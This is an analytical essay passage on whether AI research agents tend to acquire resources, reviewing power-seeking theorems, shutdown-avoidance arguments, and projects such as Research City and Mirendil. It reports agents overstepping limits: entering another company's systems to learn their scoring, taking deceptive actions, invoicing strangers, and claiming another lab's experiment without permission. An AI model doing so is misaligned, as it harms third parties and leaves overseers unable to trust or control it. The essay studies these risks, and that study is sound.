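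Agents can organise themselves into a small scientific community. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) built a network of agents to analyse cancer data. Each agent leads its own research and can search a registry for others with relevant expertise, then invite them to suggest ideas or criticise its work. The agents also review one another's reports, and the registry records how many of each agent's papers the network has accepted and how often others have cited them. An agent needs only some compute to invite another, and doesn't have to offer wages or a share in a career-making paper.

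Copies of the agent could replace many human collaborators. Chemists often work with statisticians or programmers because nobody can master every relevant field. On the electrolyte project, copies could run the simulations, analyse the test results and look for flaws in the plan. The agent would then have fewer people to persuade. This weakens the second step of the argument when a project mainly needs extra expertise.

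Copies are less useful for catching mistakes that they all make, as was the case when two agents running on the same model managed Anthropic's shop. Liu and colleagues gave their agents different areas of expertise and research styles to stop them settling too quickly on similar ideas. But the underlying model created these profiles, so the agents may have differed less than human specialists would. An experienced microscopist may recognise that the electron beam has damaged the film, using unwritten knowledge gained over years at the instrument.

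Copies also can't do the physical work. Liu and colleagues still consider laboratory tests essential for confirming their agents' findings. Anthropic's 950 agents found an enzyme system, but as of early October its function was unknown, and determining it would normally take experiments. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, imagine a future network of agents that collaborate, review one another's work and run experiments around the world. Somebody would still have to give those agents access to laboratories.

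An agent can buy some of what copies of itself lack, such as cell assembly and time on common instruments, without finding a collaborator. But spending money doesn't remove its need for a person or institution to accept legal responsibility. In the psychology experiments and Andon Labs' businesses, the people running the project had accepted that responsibility before the agents recruited anyone.

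Medical research depends much more on collaborators. A trial of a new treatment needs doctors who can identify suitable patients and whom those patients trust, and a hospital willing to take responsibility for the patients' safety. More copies of the agent could help design the trial or analyse its results, but they couldn't supply more patients. The electrolyte project might need only one collaborator, the microscopist, or none if the university's imaging centre has staff who can image the film for a fee.

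## Whether running projects produces a general ability and tendency to acquire resources

An agent that bought the solvents, booked the cycler and recruited the microscopist would have shown that it could acquire what the electrolyte project needed, at least with the name and accounts it was using. Step 5 of the argument is that the agent could do the same for a very different end, such as raising money for a company or obtaining a computing cluster for its own purposes. Even if it could, it might never do so unless someone asked.

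### What carries over from one project to another

Some of the skills the agent used in the battery project would be useful for almost any goal. It had to plan the order of tasks, guess what the microscopist cared about and write persuasive messages. Someone raising money for a restaurant needs the same skills. Language models are also more general than human specialists. The same model can draft the proposal, negotiate with the supplier and interview the technician, so if it gets better at predicting how people will react, it probably gets better at all three.

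The rest of what the agent used is specific to that setting. A successful application to the US National Institutes of Health requires an eligible investigator's signature, a record of earlier work and knowledge of what the agency's reviewers look for. A venture investor will ask about profit margins, which the application did not cover. The investigator's name might impress the investor too, but an agent acting for itself could keep using a borrowed name or account only until the owner found out.

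So far, engineering ability has not consistently carried over to raising money. The agent that handled its iPhone app's code well earned no revenue, and the AI Village's more capable 2026 agents raised less than its 2025 agents, though obstacles other than a lack of skill held both back. Newer models have mostly done much better than older ones in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where no supplier asks who the buyer is. General improvements in models therefore do seem to make them better at acquiring resources when reputation and legal standing don't matter.

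None of this directly tests step 5, which is about what an agent gains from running projects. A direct test would train one of two copies of a model on battery projects, including the purchases and proposals, and then have both copies raise money for something unrelated under the same borrowed name. If the trained copy did much better, the skill would have carried over. Without such a test, the reasonable guess is that planning and persuasion transfer well, knowledge of particular institutions transfers badly, and reputation hardly transfers at all.

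### Knowing what a project needs and obtaining it

A good planner has to know which resources a project needs, even if it can't get them. According to Levinstein and Rushing (2023) in *Robustness and Resource Control*, an agent planning towards a distant goal must distinguish how the world is from how it would like the world to be, and judge how likely each plan is to fail. It must also work backwards from the goal, identifying what would have to be true for the goal to come about, then what each of those conditions would require, until it reaches the present.

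In the electrolyte project, an agent might reason that someone has to test cells for weeks to show that a mixture charges faster in the cold, and that this requires a free cycler and the agreement of the group that owns it. An agent that could not reason this way would be of little use even if people did all the buying, because it could not tell them what to buy. But the other group still decides whether the project gets the cycler, and an agent with no email account could list everything the project needs without being able to obtain any of it.

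Levinstein and Rushing distinguish two kinds of power. One is control over resources that matter to humanity, such as money, lithium or other people's labour. The other, which they call goal robust power, is being in a position to reach one's own goal despite surprises. For example, a traveller who can afford a taxi can still reach the airport if the bus breaks down. They expect any capable planner to seek goal robust power, but to seek control of resources only where its goal calls for that. They suggest that a great mathematician would cross the street for $10 million but might not give up a large part of a working life to get rich. An agent that wanted to compute digits of π might do better by relying on a healthy economy to make and improve chips than by seizing the chip factories.

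They put the chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%, a personal estimate that isn't derived from their analysis. The analysis does suggest why a planner would want spare resources. A sensible agent would book more microscope time than it expected to use, and would want a reserve of money, because cells often fail in unexpected ways.

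Step 6 is the claim that an agent cannot be useful without a general skill at acquiring resources. This looks right for planning, since an agent that couldn't work out what a project needs would be no good for research. It is less clear for persuasion, which an agent needs only if it has to deal with funders and colleagues itself. It is wrong for the remaining part of the skill, the accounts, signatures and reputation that turn a request into a resource, because people can withhold these without making the agent any worse at technical work such as chemistry.

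### When greater skill means acquiring more

An agent that becomes very good at acquiring resources may or may not acquire more of them, depending on how it decides when to stop. In a small invented example, the agent's chance of success with *r* units of a resource is 1 − exp(−*r*/10), and success is worth 100 to it. With no resources it is sure to fail, and every 23 or so additional units cut its chance of failure by 90%. Each unit it acquires lowers the agent's payoff by *c*, which covers money, effort and anything else it minds giving up.

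An agent that maximises its expected gain chooses *r* to make 100(1 − exp(−*r*/10)) − *cr* as large as possible. One more unit adds about 10 exp(−*r*/10) to the value, so the agent keeps acquiring until this falls to *c*, which happens at *r* = 10 ln(10/*c*). If *c* is 1, it acquires 23 units and succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent gets better at acquiring, so that each unit costs it only 0.1, it acquires 46 units and succeeds 99% of the time. Its goal has not changed and success is worth no more to it than before, but the second 23 units, which add 9 to the expected value, now cost 2.3 instead of 23.

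Another agent aims only for a 90% chance of success at the lowest cost. It stops at 23 units in both cases, and greater skill only saves it money. Skill therefore leads a maximising agent to acquire more, but need not do so for an agent that stops once the result is good enough.

The satisfied agent is restrained only because it picks the plan that uses the fewest resources. An agent that accepted any plan with at least a 90% chance of success could accept one that used 460 units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, also worry that an agent could easily clear such a threshold by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal for it. A higher threshold also requires more resources. An agent would need 46 units to be 99% sure of success and 69 to be 99.9% sure. Funders of expensive projects may well ask for such reliability.

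The cost *c* also depends on what the agent wants. Some people have suggested to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost, and so probably would. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling its costs low assumes something about its desires. In the example, suppose that training has given the maximiser a dislike of acquiring things, worth 0.9 per unit. When its skill improves and the outlay per unit falls from 1 to 0.1, its full cost falls only from 1.9 to 1. The amount it acquires then rises from about 17 units to 23, whereas without the dislike it would rise from 23 to 46. A dislike of 10 or more per unit would stop it from acquiring anything.

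In the example, acquiring more resources stays equally hard however much the agent takes. A real allocation committee would become harder to persuade with each request, which would limit how much a maximiser could acquire. However, taking compute from someone else's idle machines might not get harder.

### A model of an agent that takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a much more general model to test Omohundro's claim that almost any capable agent would want resources. Their universe has a finite number of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Having more resources makes more actions possible and never rules any out. Actions can consume or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the strategy that gives the highest total score.

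The results depend on a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that always gives back the resources it uses and at some point produces extra ones. One example is building solar panels, which eventually repay the energy used to make them. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in a region. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with a strategy that is already the best available, at least one of the best strategies collects resources from that region. If the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of the best strategies collect resources from the region.

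An agent may take a region's resources even if it cares about the region. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach in all the other regions without outside resources, and let Δ*u* be the most that the state of this region can matter to the agent. If the region's resources would allow a total above *u* + Δ*u* elsewhere, every best strategy collects them. Suppose a neighbouring group's computers are idle at night, and an agent cares a little about the group's wish to be asked before anyone uses them. According to the model, the agent uses the computers without asking if the gain to the electrolyte project outweighs how much it cares about that wish.

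A toy version, the Bit Universe, gives a stronger result. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently leaves an X, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It tries to maximize the number of 1s, giving some regions more weight than others. If a region has no weight, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as that region has cells, the agent burns all of the region's cells except perhaps one. If the region does have weight, the agent converts or burns its 0s until at most one is left. In both cases, inhabitants who liked the region's original pattern lose it.

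The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also trades for resources, but only for as long as trading brings in more than taking would. An agent much weaker than the institutions around it would therefore mostly ask for resources and pay for them. The model qualifies several writers' earlier argument that intelligent systems would become cooperative because trade is profitable. The danger Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe comes when an agent gains some action that people cannot prevent and that brings in far more than trade does.

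The model leaves out a great deal, as the paper acknowledges. Its agent knows what every action will do and can compare all possible strategies, which no real system can. The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so the model handles damage to the agent, or extra computing power for it, only clumsily. Other agents appear only as part of the way a region responds, so the model cannot represent a rival that plans ahead. The theorems are also weaker than the paper's early claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". They establish that the best strategies include some action that produces resources in a region. The near-total stripping occurs in the Bit Universe, where the agent can do nothing except burn cells and flip them.

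The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model assumes most of what it seems to prove. It assumes an agent that doesn't care about people, and such an agent will treat them badly. The weights in the Bit Universe come from outside, presumably from whoever designs the agent. Designers could give a very large weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then move resources into that region.

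This reply answers the case of indifference but not the whole model. A heavily weighted region still ends up full of 1s, whatever its inhabitants wanted, so the designers would also have to score its states the way the inhabitants do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend something close to this as one of two ways to avoid the danger; the other is not to build powerful maximisers. Thorstad also suggests simpler safeguards, such as having the agent ignore any action that people would probably judge to be catastrophic. That might well stop an agent from stripping the biosphere, but it wouldn't stop one from borrowing the neighbouring group's idle computers, because nobody would call that a catastrophe.

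### What most goals would favour

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what an agent would do under most possible goals. In their model, the agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. They define a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many goals. To judge what most goals favour, they take a goal and shuffle which states carry which rewards. If one action opens up copies of all the options that another does, plus others, then at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown leaves an agent stuck in a single state, so most goals favour avoiding it, at least for agents that care about their average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by the ghosts can reach only the final screen. The theorems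 apply only to perfectly optimal behaviour in finite models. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. They also point out that real goals are not random shuffles, because designers try to choose good rewards.

Critics have objected to both the shuffling and the step from what is useful to an agent to what it will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that resources and power would help most agents reach their goals, that many agents would probably pursue them, and that they would do so to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad could use more money for many things but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Arguments for the first claim therefore don't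 establish the second, let alone the third.

The page *Instrumental Convergence* on the website If Anyone Builds It defends the thesis by comparing AI systems to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all stop for fuel. The comparison fits the first claim and a modest version of the second, but drivers stop buying fuel once they have enough, and hardly any try to own the supply. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without necessarily destroying every competitor, since they may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The second claim matters most for the electrolyte project. An agent that quietly ran its simulations on another group's account would show a worrying tendency to acquire resources, though it would be nowhere near disempowering anyone.

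Thorstad objects to the shuffling with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in each of which the agent does something like count sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. One could accept this, in which case the designers have an easy way to retire a troublesome agent. Or one could say that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

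A second objection is that training does not assign values at random. A person who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had the opposite values and robbed her. We can infer little from this about how likely the robbery was, because upbringing does not assign values at random either. An agent that learned from examples of good laboratory practice would be much more likely to value permission than a count of possible goals suggests.

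However, training does go wrong, and in one of Thorstad's own examples it produced a tendency to acquire things. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It learned to do this because picking up a key had usually led to a reward, not by reasoning that keys were useful. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on vast amounts of human writing would make so crude a mistake. That seems right for keys and chests, but a research agent whose successful projects had nearly always been well funded might make a subtler mistake and learn to ask for money it did not need.

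Gallow grants the proponents that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent would want, and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible ones. On that assumption, the agent is equally likely to prefer either option in a single choice between two. Resources can also be useful to an agent without being worth the time needed to acquire them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow values the time it would take to become one more than the money. Likewise, an agent that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to delay by hoarding resources.

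Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or even towards survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it lives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires would probably pull the trigger.

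Christian Tarsney gives the fullest reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even run a small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or compute can enlarge the set in this way, because they raise the chance of success at whatever an agent is trying to do, but warns that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

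The two philosophers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gallow's even odds apply to single choices, in which each option is one lottery and neither contains the other. When choices lead to further choices, both find that agents lean towards options that leave more choices open. They disagree about whether money does this. It does if the agent gives up nothing to get it and doesn't care how it was obtained. A grant doesn't meet these conditions, because it takes months to win and commits the winner to a particular project, which closes off some options while opening others. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind.

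Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will take the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants to get one outcome will take the second, because the probability of that outcome is then 1/2 instead of 1/3. Ranking one option as giving more power therefore can't predict the choice of an agent whose goals are unknown.

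For this reason, Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and rather little about agents in a world like today's, where power is spread among many parties and pursuing it is risky. A research agent is in the second situation, because its funders, suppliers and instrument owners can all refuse it, and trying to control any of them would probably end the project. So the mathematics gives no strong reason to expect such agents to tend to acquire resources. It does not rule out that tendency either, because it assumes nothing is known about an agent's goals, whereas developers know how they train their agents. The behavior of trained agents is better evidence of whether they have the tendency.

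### Access that nobody had granted

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, reported in June that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The following month, OpenAI agents in an evaluation entered another company's systems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident together (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation scored them.

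This was a tendency to acquire resources, because the agents obtained access that nobody had offered them, but it was tied to a task. They appear to have sought the access for information about their scores, which gives no sign that they wished to accumulate resources for later. They therefore resembled the maximiser in the worked example more than the key collector. The distinction would matter little to the company whose systems they entered, but it suggests that the problem is most likely in hard tasks where the agent is strongly driven to raise a score and nobody has closed off some way of doing so. Agents can seek money for the same kind of reason, as did the ones that sent invoices to strangers when told to earn as much as possible.

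The incident also weakens one reason for optimism, Thorstad's argument that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Such an answer shows that a model knows the objection, but not that the objection will still affect what it does many hours into a difficult task, when it is working towards a score. The agents in the July evaluation were different and far more capable models, and whatever they understood about other people's property did not stop them from entering it.

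The break-in is much weaker evidence about lawful acquisition, because the agents needed skill at finding software flaws and did not need the company's consent. They might have been very bad or very good at winning a grant or recruiting a microscopist. The incident also does not show that agents that are good at obtaining things by consent are more inclined to take them without it. An agent that could get microscope time by asking would have less reason to break into the booking system, unless asking took much longer.

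## Arrangements in which humans obtain the resources

A laboratory can have people obtain the resources its agent uses. If a chemist wins the grant and books the microscope, the agent can still plan the electrolyte experiments and interpret the results. Step 3 of the argument, that the agent obtains the inputs itself, then no longer holds. But depending on where in the process people take over, the agent may need almost none of the skills for obtaining resources or nearly all of them.

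### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, people give the agent a budget of money or compute along with the task, and the agent returns results and a record of what it spent. It has to spend the budget well but doesn't have to persuade anyone to provide it. Hugging Face's *autoresearch for data* describes a team that gave an agent its cluster of chips to find a better mix of training data for a model. The agent does this research without asking for more chips. When a training run finishes, it compares the scores on 10 benchmarks with those of earlier runs and writes what it learned in a logbook for later agents.

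An agent whose job is to make money must still acquire resources after a person gives it a budget. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* follows Tally, an agent that runs a business. A person opened the accounts and gave Tally a prepaid card with $100 on it, and Tally has 60 days to bring in $10,000. The card limits what Tally can lose, but Tally still has to win customers, and it had none by the end of the second day. Tally's log also records a weakness that any granted budget could have. A file named STOP is meant to shut Tally down, but in the cloud this works only if Tally obeys it, whereas the card and the restricted access keys limit Tally even if it disobeys.

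With a *needs list*, the agent works out what the project requires and people obtain it. The agent might ask for half a litre of solvent with less than 10 parts per million of water, and three weeks on a battery cycler. It has to plan well and write exact specifications, because the buyer may know nothing about batteries. It must also explain its requests to people who can refuse them, though it doesn't need to bargain with suppliers. These people are easier to persuade than a funder because they want the project to succeed. But if they cut every request by a sixth, the agent may learn to ask for 60 cells when it needs 50. They could catch this by comparing the agent's requests with what it uses.

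With a *drafted request*, the agent finds the supplier, compares the quotes or writes the grant application, and a person approves or rejects the result before it goes out. The psychology agents that drafted a study on Prolific for people to launch worked this way. The agent needs almost all of the skill that step 4 describes, including a sense of what a reviewer hopes to read, and lacks only the authority to make commitments on anyone's behalf. This arrangement guards against misuse of the skill as long as the people who approve the drafts read them properly, but it does not prevent the agent from having the skill.

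The last possibility is a *competitive pool*, in which people hold a stock of money or compute and agents bid for shares of it. The agents may never deal with anyone outside, but each has to convince whoever judges the bids that its project deserves the resources more than the others do.

### Research City

*A Society of Researchers* (2026), by Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone of the company Transformer Lab, describes Research City, a competitive pool of thousands of agents that do AI research. The only scarce resource in Research City is credit, which pays for compute. A human, called the mayor, opens a call for proposals with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs to invite.

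The labs consist of principal investigators, which in Research City are agents that keep their identity and records from one project to the next. Each principal investigator in an invited lab either submits a proposal with a method and a budget, or declines by writing a full document arguing that the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges score each proposal independently. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is worth the risk. The highest-scoring proposals win grants until the money for that call runs out, and any leftover credit returns to the city. Each winner then directs about a hundred agents to carry out the project.

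The mayor writes calls and chooses whom to invite, and can also change how the judges review and how much credit the city has. The mayor never tells a principal investigator what to work on. Once a call is open, no human has to act until the results arrive.

About 10,000 agents have done research in the city, counting a few hundred principal investigators and their groups. The labs have filed about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. If they won 30, one in five proposals succeeded, which is close to the rate at many human funders.

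The mayor first asked for improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, without specifying a technique. The labs read the literature and proposed to study growth, which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One early paper reported a small gain but left open whether the compute used to train the smaller model should be included in the total. A lab that had not been involved then won a grant to rebuild the whole training pipeline and count all the compute. It found that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle the matter.

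The agents in Research City could do useful research without obtaining anything from outside it because they needed only compute. Agents researching batteries would also need solvents, cyclers and someone to image the film on the electrode, and people would have to secure these before the agents could compete for them. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared Research City with simpler ways of organising agents on the same amount of compute, so nobody knows how much the competition contributes.

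The agents still practise writing bids for resources. This is only a narrow part of acquisition, since they never exchange messages with the judges and so cannot bargain or build a relationship with them. But a human panel also asks whether a method is sound and whether the work is worth the money, so an agent that learned to satisfy these judges would probably write better applications elsewhere.

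Competition can reward good writing as much as good science. Suppose that a proposal's score is the sum of the project's quality and the persuasiveness of the writing, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If the top fifth of proposals win, the winners will on average be about one standard deviation above the overall mean in both quality and persuasiveness. Asaria and colleagues do not describe training the underlying models on the winning bids, but a developer who did so would be training them to write persuasively as well as to propose good projects.

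A pool can require less of agents than this. Asaria and colleagues mention another design, MACC, which rewards agents for results and successful reproductions after the work is done, so they don't have to promise anything beforehand. They also suggest drawing lots among proposals near the funding line if the judges can see an agent's reputation. Extra polish would then help less near the line, because two proposals of nearly equal merit would have the same chance.

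Research City has already had some of the same problems as human funders. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred, because an agent can write one with very little effort. Asaria and colleagues are considering an application fee, a cap on proposals from each lab, or a quick screening before full review. The US National Institutes of Health chose a cap for much the same reason.

One agent also looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, adopted another lab's experiment without permission as its own earlier work and cited the results. The city had rules for credit but none for this, and Asaria and colleagues concluded that such controls cover only the resources that the designers thought to include. They consider the size of the pool the natural point of human control, because calls, invitations and review instructions are all text, which agents could rewrite. A fixed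 pool would limit agents only if the computers themselves blocked any job started without spending credit.

### Laboratory heads and the Manhattan Project

Human scientists have long divided their work in a similar way. *Science in Action* (1987), by the French anthropologist Bruno Latour, describes the head of a Californian laboratory, "the boss", who was promoting research on a newly found brain substance. The boss spent the week travelling to meet officials, drug companies and instrument makers. A colleague stayed at the bench and regarded the work there as the real science and the boss's trips as politics.

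Latour thought that the boss and the colleague could each work only because of the other. The colleague could spend all day on experiments because the boss was away finding money for them, and the more expensive the experiments became, the more the boss had to travel. The boss, in turn, needed new experimental results to interest anyone. Latour contrasted them with an electronics engineer in Brazil who had failed to keep outside backers interested. With nobody to bring in support, the engineer could not remain a specialist for long. The Scientist's *An Adept and Amusing Analysis of Science*, a review of the book, sums up Latour's view of science as a loose network of alliances that ties people in laboratories to consumers and politicians.

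In the laboratory Latour describes, a bench worker did research that took great scientific skill, while the boss raised the funds. An agent could do the bench worker's job. But the boss was also a scientist, who could answer a drug company's technical questions and judge which results would impress it. The example therefore shows that one scientist can raise support for another's work. It is weaker evidence that an administrator could do so for an agent whose work the administrator did not understand.

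The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, separated obtaining resources from doing research more sharply. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer with no training in nuclear physics, ran the project, while the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. Within days of his appointment in September 1942, Groves had obtained the highest priority rating for scarce wartime materials. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, bought more than a thousand tons of uranium ore that a Belgian mining company had stored in New York. Nichols also borrowed thousands of tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead of copper in electromagnets, because the war effort needed the copper.

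Physicists at Los Alamos got oscilloscopes and chemicals through something like a needs list, without ever meeting a supplier. Scientists requested supplies, and buyers in Los Angeles ordered them for the University of California, which held the contract to run the laboratory. Suppliers sent the goods to a warehouse in Los Angeles, and staff forwarded them to New Mexico so that the laboratory's location stayed secret.

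Oppenheimer could not leave recruiting to the army, however. He travelled the country to persuade physicists with good jobs to move to a remote plateau for work that nobody could fully describe to them. He had first accepted Groves's plan to make the scientists army officers, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists he badly wanted, objected, and Groves agreed to let the laboratory start with civilian staff. Groves could supply salaries and houses, but the recruits wanted to hear about the work and the working conditions from another physicist.

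The laboratory's needs also kept changing. Oppenheimer initially planned for about a hundred scientists and technicians, but within a year of the laboratory's opening several thousand people, including families, lived on the site. In 1944 the physicists found that their plutonium bomb design would not work and had to reorganise the laboratory around a different one. Only they could tell Groves what the new design required. Groves had advantages that a university purchasing officer lacks, such as the president's backing and about $2 billion.

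Both precedents suggest that people can take over raising money and buying supplies if someone who understands the science tells them what to get and why it matters. An agent could provide that guidance by explaining its work accurately to one well-informed person, which takes less skill than persuading a stranger. Recruiting depends more on the technical leader. The electrolyte project would need a chemist who understands the agent's plan well enough to discuss it with the microscopist.

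### Designs that would leave out the skill

Besides these arrangements, which change the agent's job, some researchers have proposed changing the AI system itself. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described *STEM AI*, a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also examine the model's internal workings to make sure it was reasoning only about those subjects. A system that had never modelled people would be much less able to deceive them, and it would not know how to persuade a funder.

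STEM AI challenges step 6 most directly, because it could be very useful with hardly any skill at persuasion. It might predict which solvent mixtures stay stable in the cold, or work out how a protein folds. But it could not do anything that requires understanding people, such as running a company, teaching or writing proposals. Hubinger worried mainly that it could not help align later AI systems with human wishes. It could therefore speed up technology, including the development of more powerful AI, without making that AI safer.

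The restriction may also be hard to enforce. Hubinger noted that a model that thinks only about science could still build other models that think about people. The training data are another difficulty, since even a chemistry paper names its authors and thanks a funder. Developers of today's leading models start with vast amounts of ordinary human writing, most of which they would have to give up.

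In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed dividing advanced AI abilities among many separate services, each of which would do a limited task and then stop. For the battery project, one service might suggest mixtures, another design the tests and another compare suppliers' quotes. Another service could write grant applications, but it would have no project of its own, and people would decide when to use it.

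Drexler's design lacks the continuity of a single long-running agent. An agent that has run the project for months may remember that the team rejected a mixture because of a leaking seal, and realise that the mixture is worth retesting. With separate services, people have to notice such connections or build another service that does. If that service plans the whole project and calls on the others as needed, the collection may behave much like a single agent, and people would again have to control what it can buy.

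*Scientist AI*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would have no goals and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the cells are losing capacity, and the system considers damp solvent and the new mixture equally likely causes, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. A test that identifies the right cause 90% of the time would remove 0.53 bits on average, and one that does so 99% of the time would remove 0.92. The chemist could then decide whether the better test was worth its price.

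Unlike STEM AI, this system could contain a great deal of knowledge about people. The chemist could ask how likely a funder was to accept each of a hundred draft proposals and send the one with the best chance. The system would therefore have much of the knowledge needed to obtain resources, but it would not act by itself. Someone would have to ask each question and carry out each experiment, unless developers connected the system to an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggested one such use, in which Scientist AI estimates the risk that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. An agent with this safeguard could still have all the skill it needs to raise money.

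### Researcher-directed work today

In 2026, companies mostly use AI for research by giving general-purpose agents a budget and having people direct the work, an arrangement that none of the three designs describes. Mirendil (2026), a start-up that builds tools for AI research, reports that one researcher working with agents trained a competitive coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of compute. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code and helped to run experiments and find faults, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026). The researcher chose which approaches to pursue and assessed the results.

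People had obtained the money and the chips. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in its first round. The compute for this model cost less than 5% of that. Mirendil also has a multi-year agreement to use Google's cloud. Its founders include former researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their records gave investors a reason for confidence that no agent could have supplied. In November, three weeks after announcing the model, Mirendil announced another $1 billion in funding. The agents' work may have helped to raise that money, as the bench worker's results helped the boss in Latour's account, but the company's reports don't show how much it helped.

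The project also had to obtain fewer resources than such work usually requires. It used public code and web pages and bought no licensed data, according to the Chinese news report *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026). The agents replaced a large engineering team that Mirendil would otherwise have had to recruit. Compute was then the main resource left to obtain, and 杨 expects researchers to spend more of their time planning how to use it.

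Resolution, an alignment research organisation, used a similar arrangement for a mathematical project. In September its agents translated a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, writing about 600,000 lines of Lean in a week. EconoTimes reports that the project cost about $135,000 and that a researcher stepped in at about 30 points. The only resource to obtain was computing, which Resolution paid for.

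These are strong examples of useful agents that rely on people to obtain resources, and they count against step 6. But both projects needed little except compute. A laboratory that tried the same with battery cells would need a person available to receive deliveries, get safety approvals and work with the microscopist.

### Who may sign, hold money and receive grants

The law also keeps people involved, but not at every step. In the US, as elsewhere, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own money or owe a debt. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract that binds whoever used it, even if no person looked at the terms. When GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service in Andon Labs' test, it was therefore being stricter than the law in most states, where its click could have bound the company.

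Courts have applied similar reasoning to mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A university might well be held liable in the same way if its agent promised a supplier too much. The university therefore has a good reason to approve the agent's contracts before they are signed, though the law generally doesn't require it to.

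Banks are stricter about who opens an account. US rules require them to collect each new customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth for individuals. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to identify a person who controls it and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. The account holder can then give an agent a card or online access, as Tally's owner did.

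US federal research grants mostly go to organisations. For a university scientist's grant, the university is the legal recipient, and one of its officials signs the agreement. Most scientists can't sign for their university but still write the proposals, so rules about signatures alone would let an agent do everything except sign. The National Institutes of Health also restricts the work of preparing proposals, by refusing those that AI has substantially developed.

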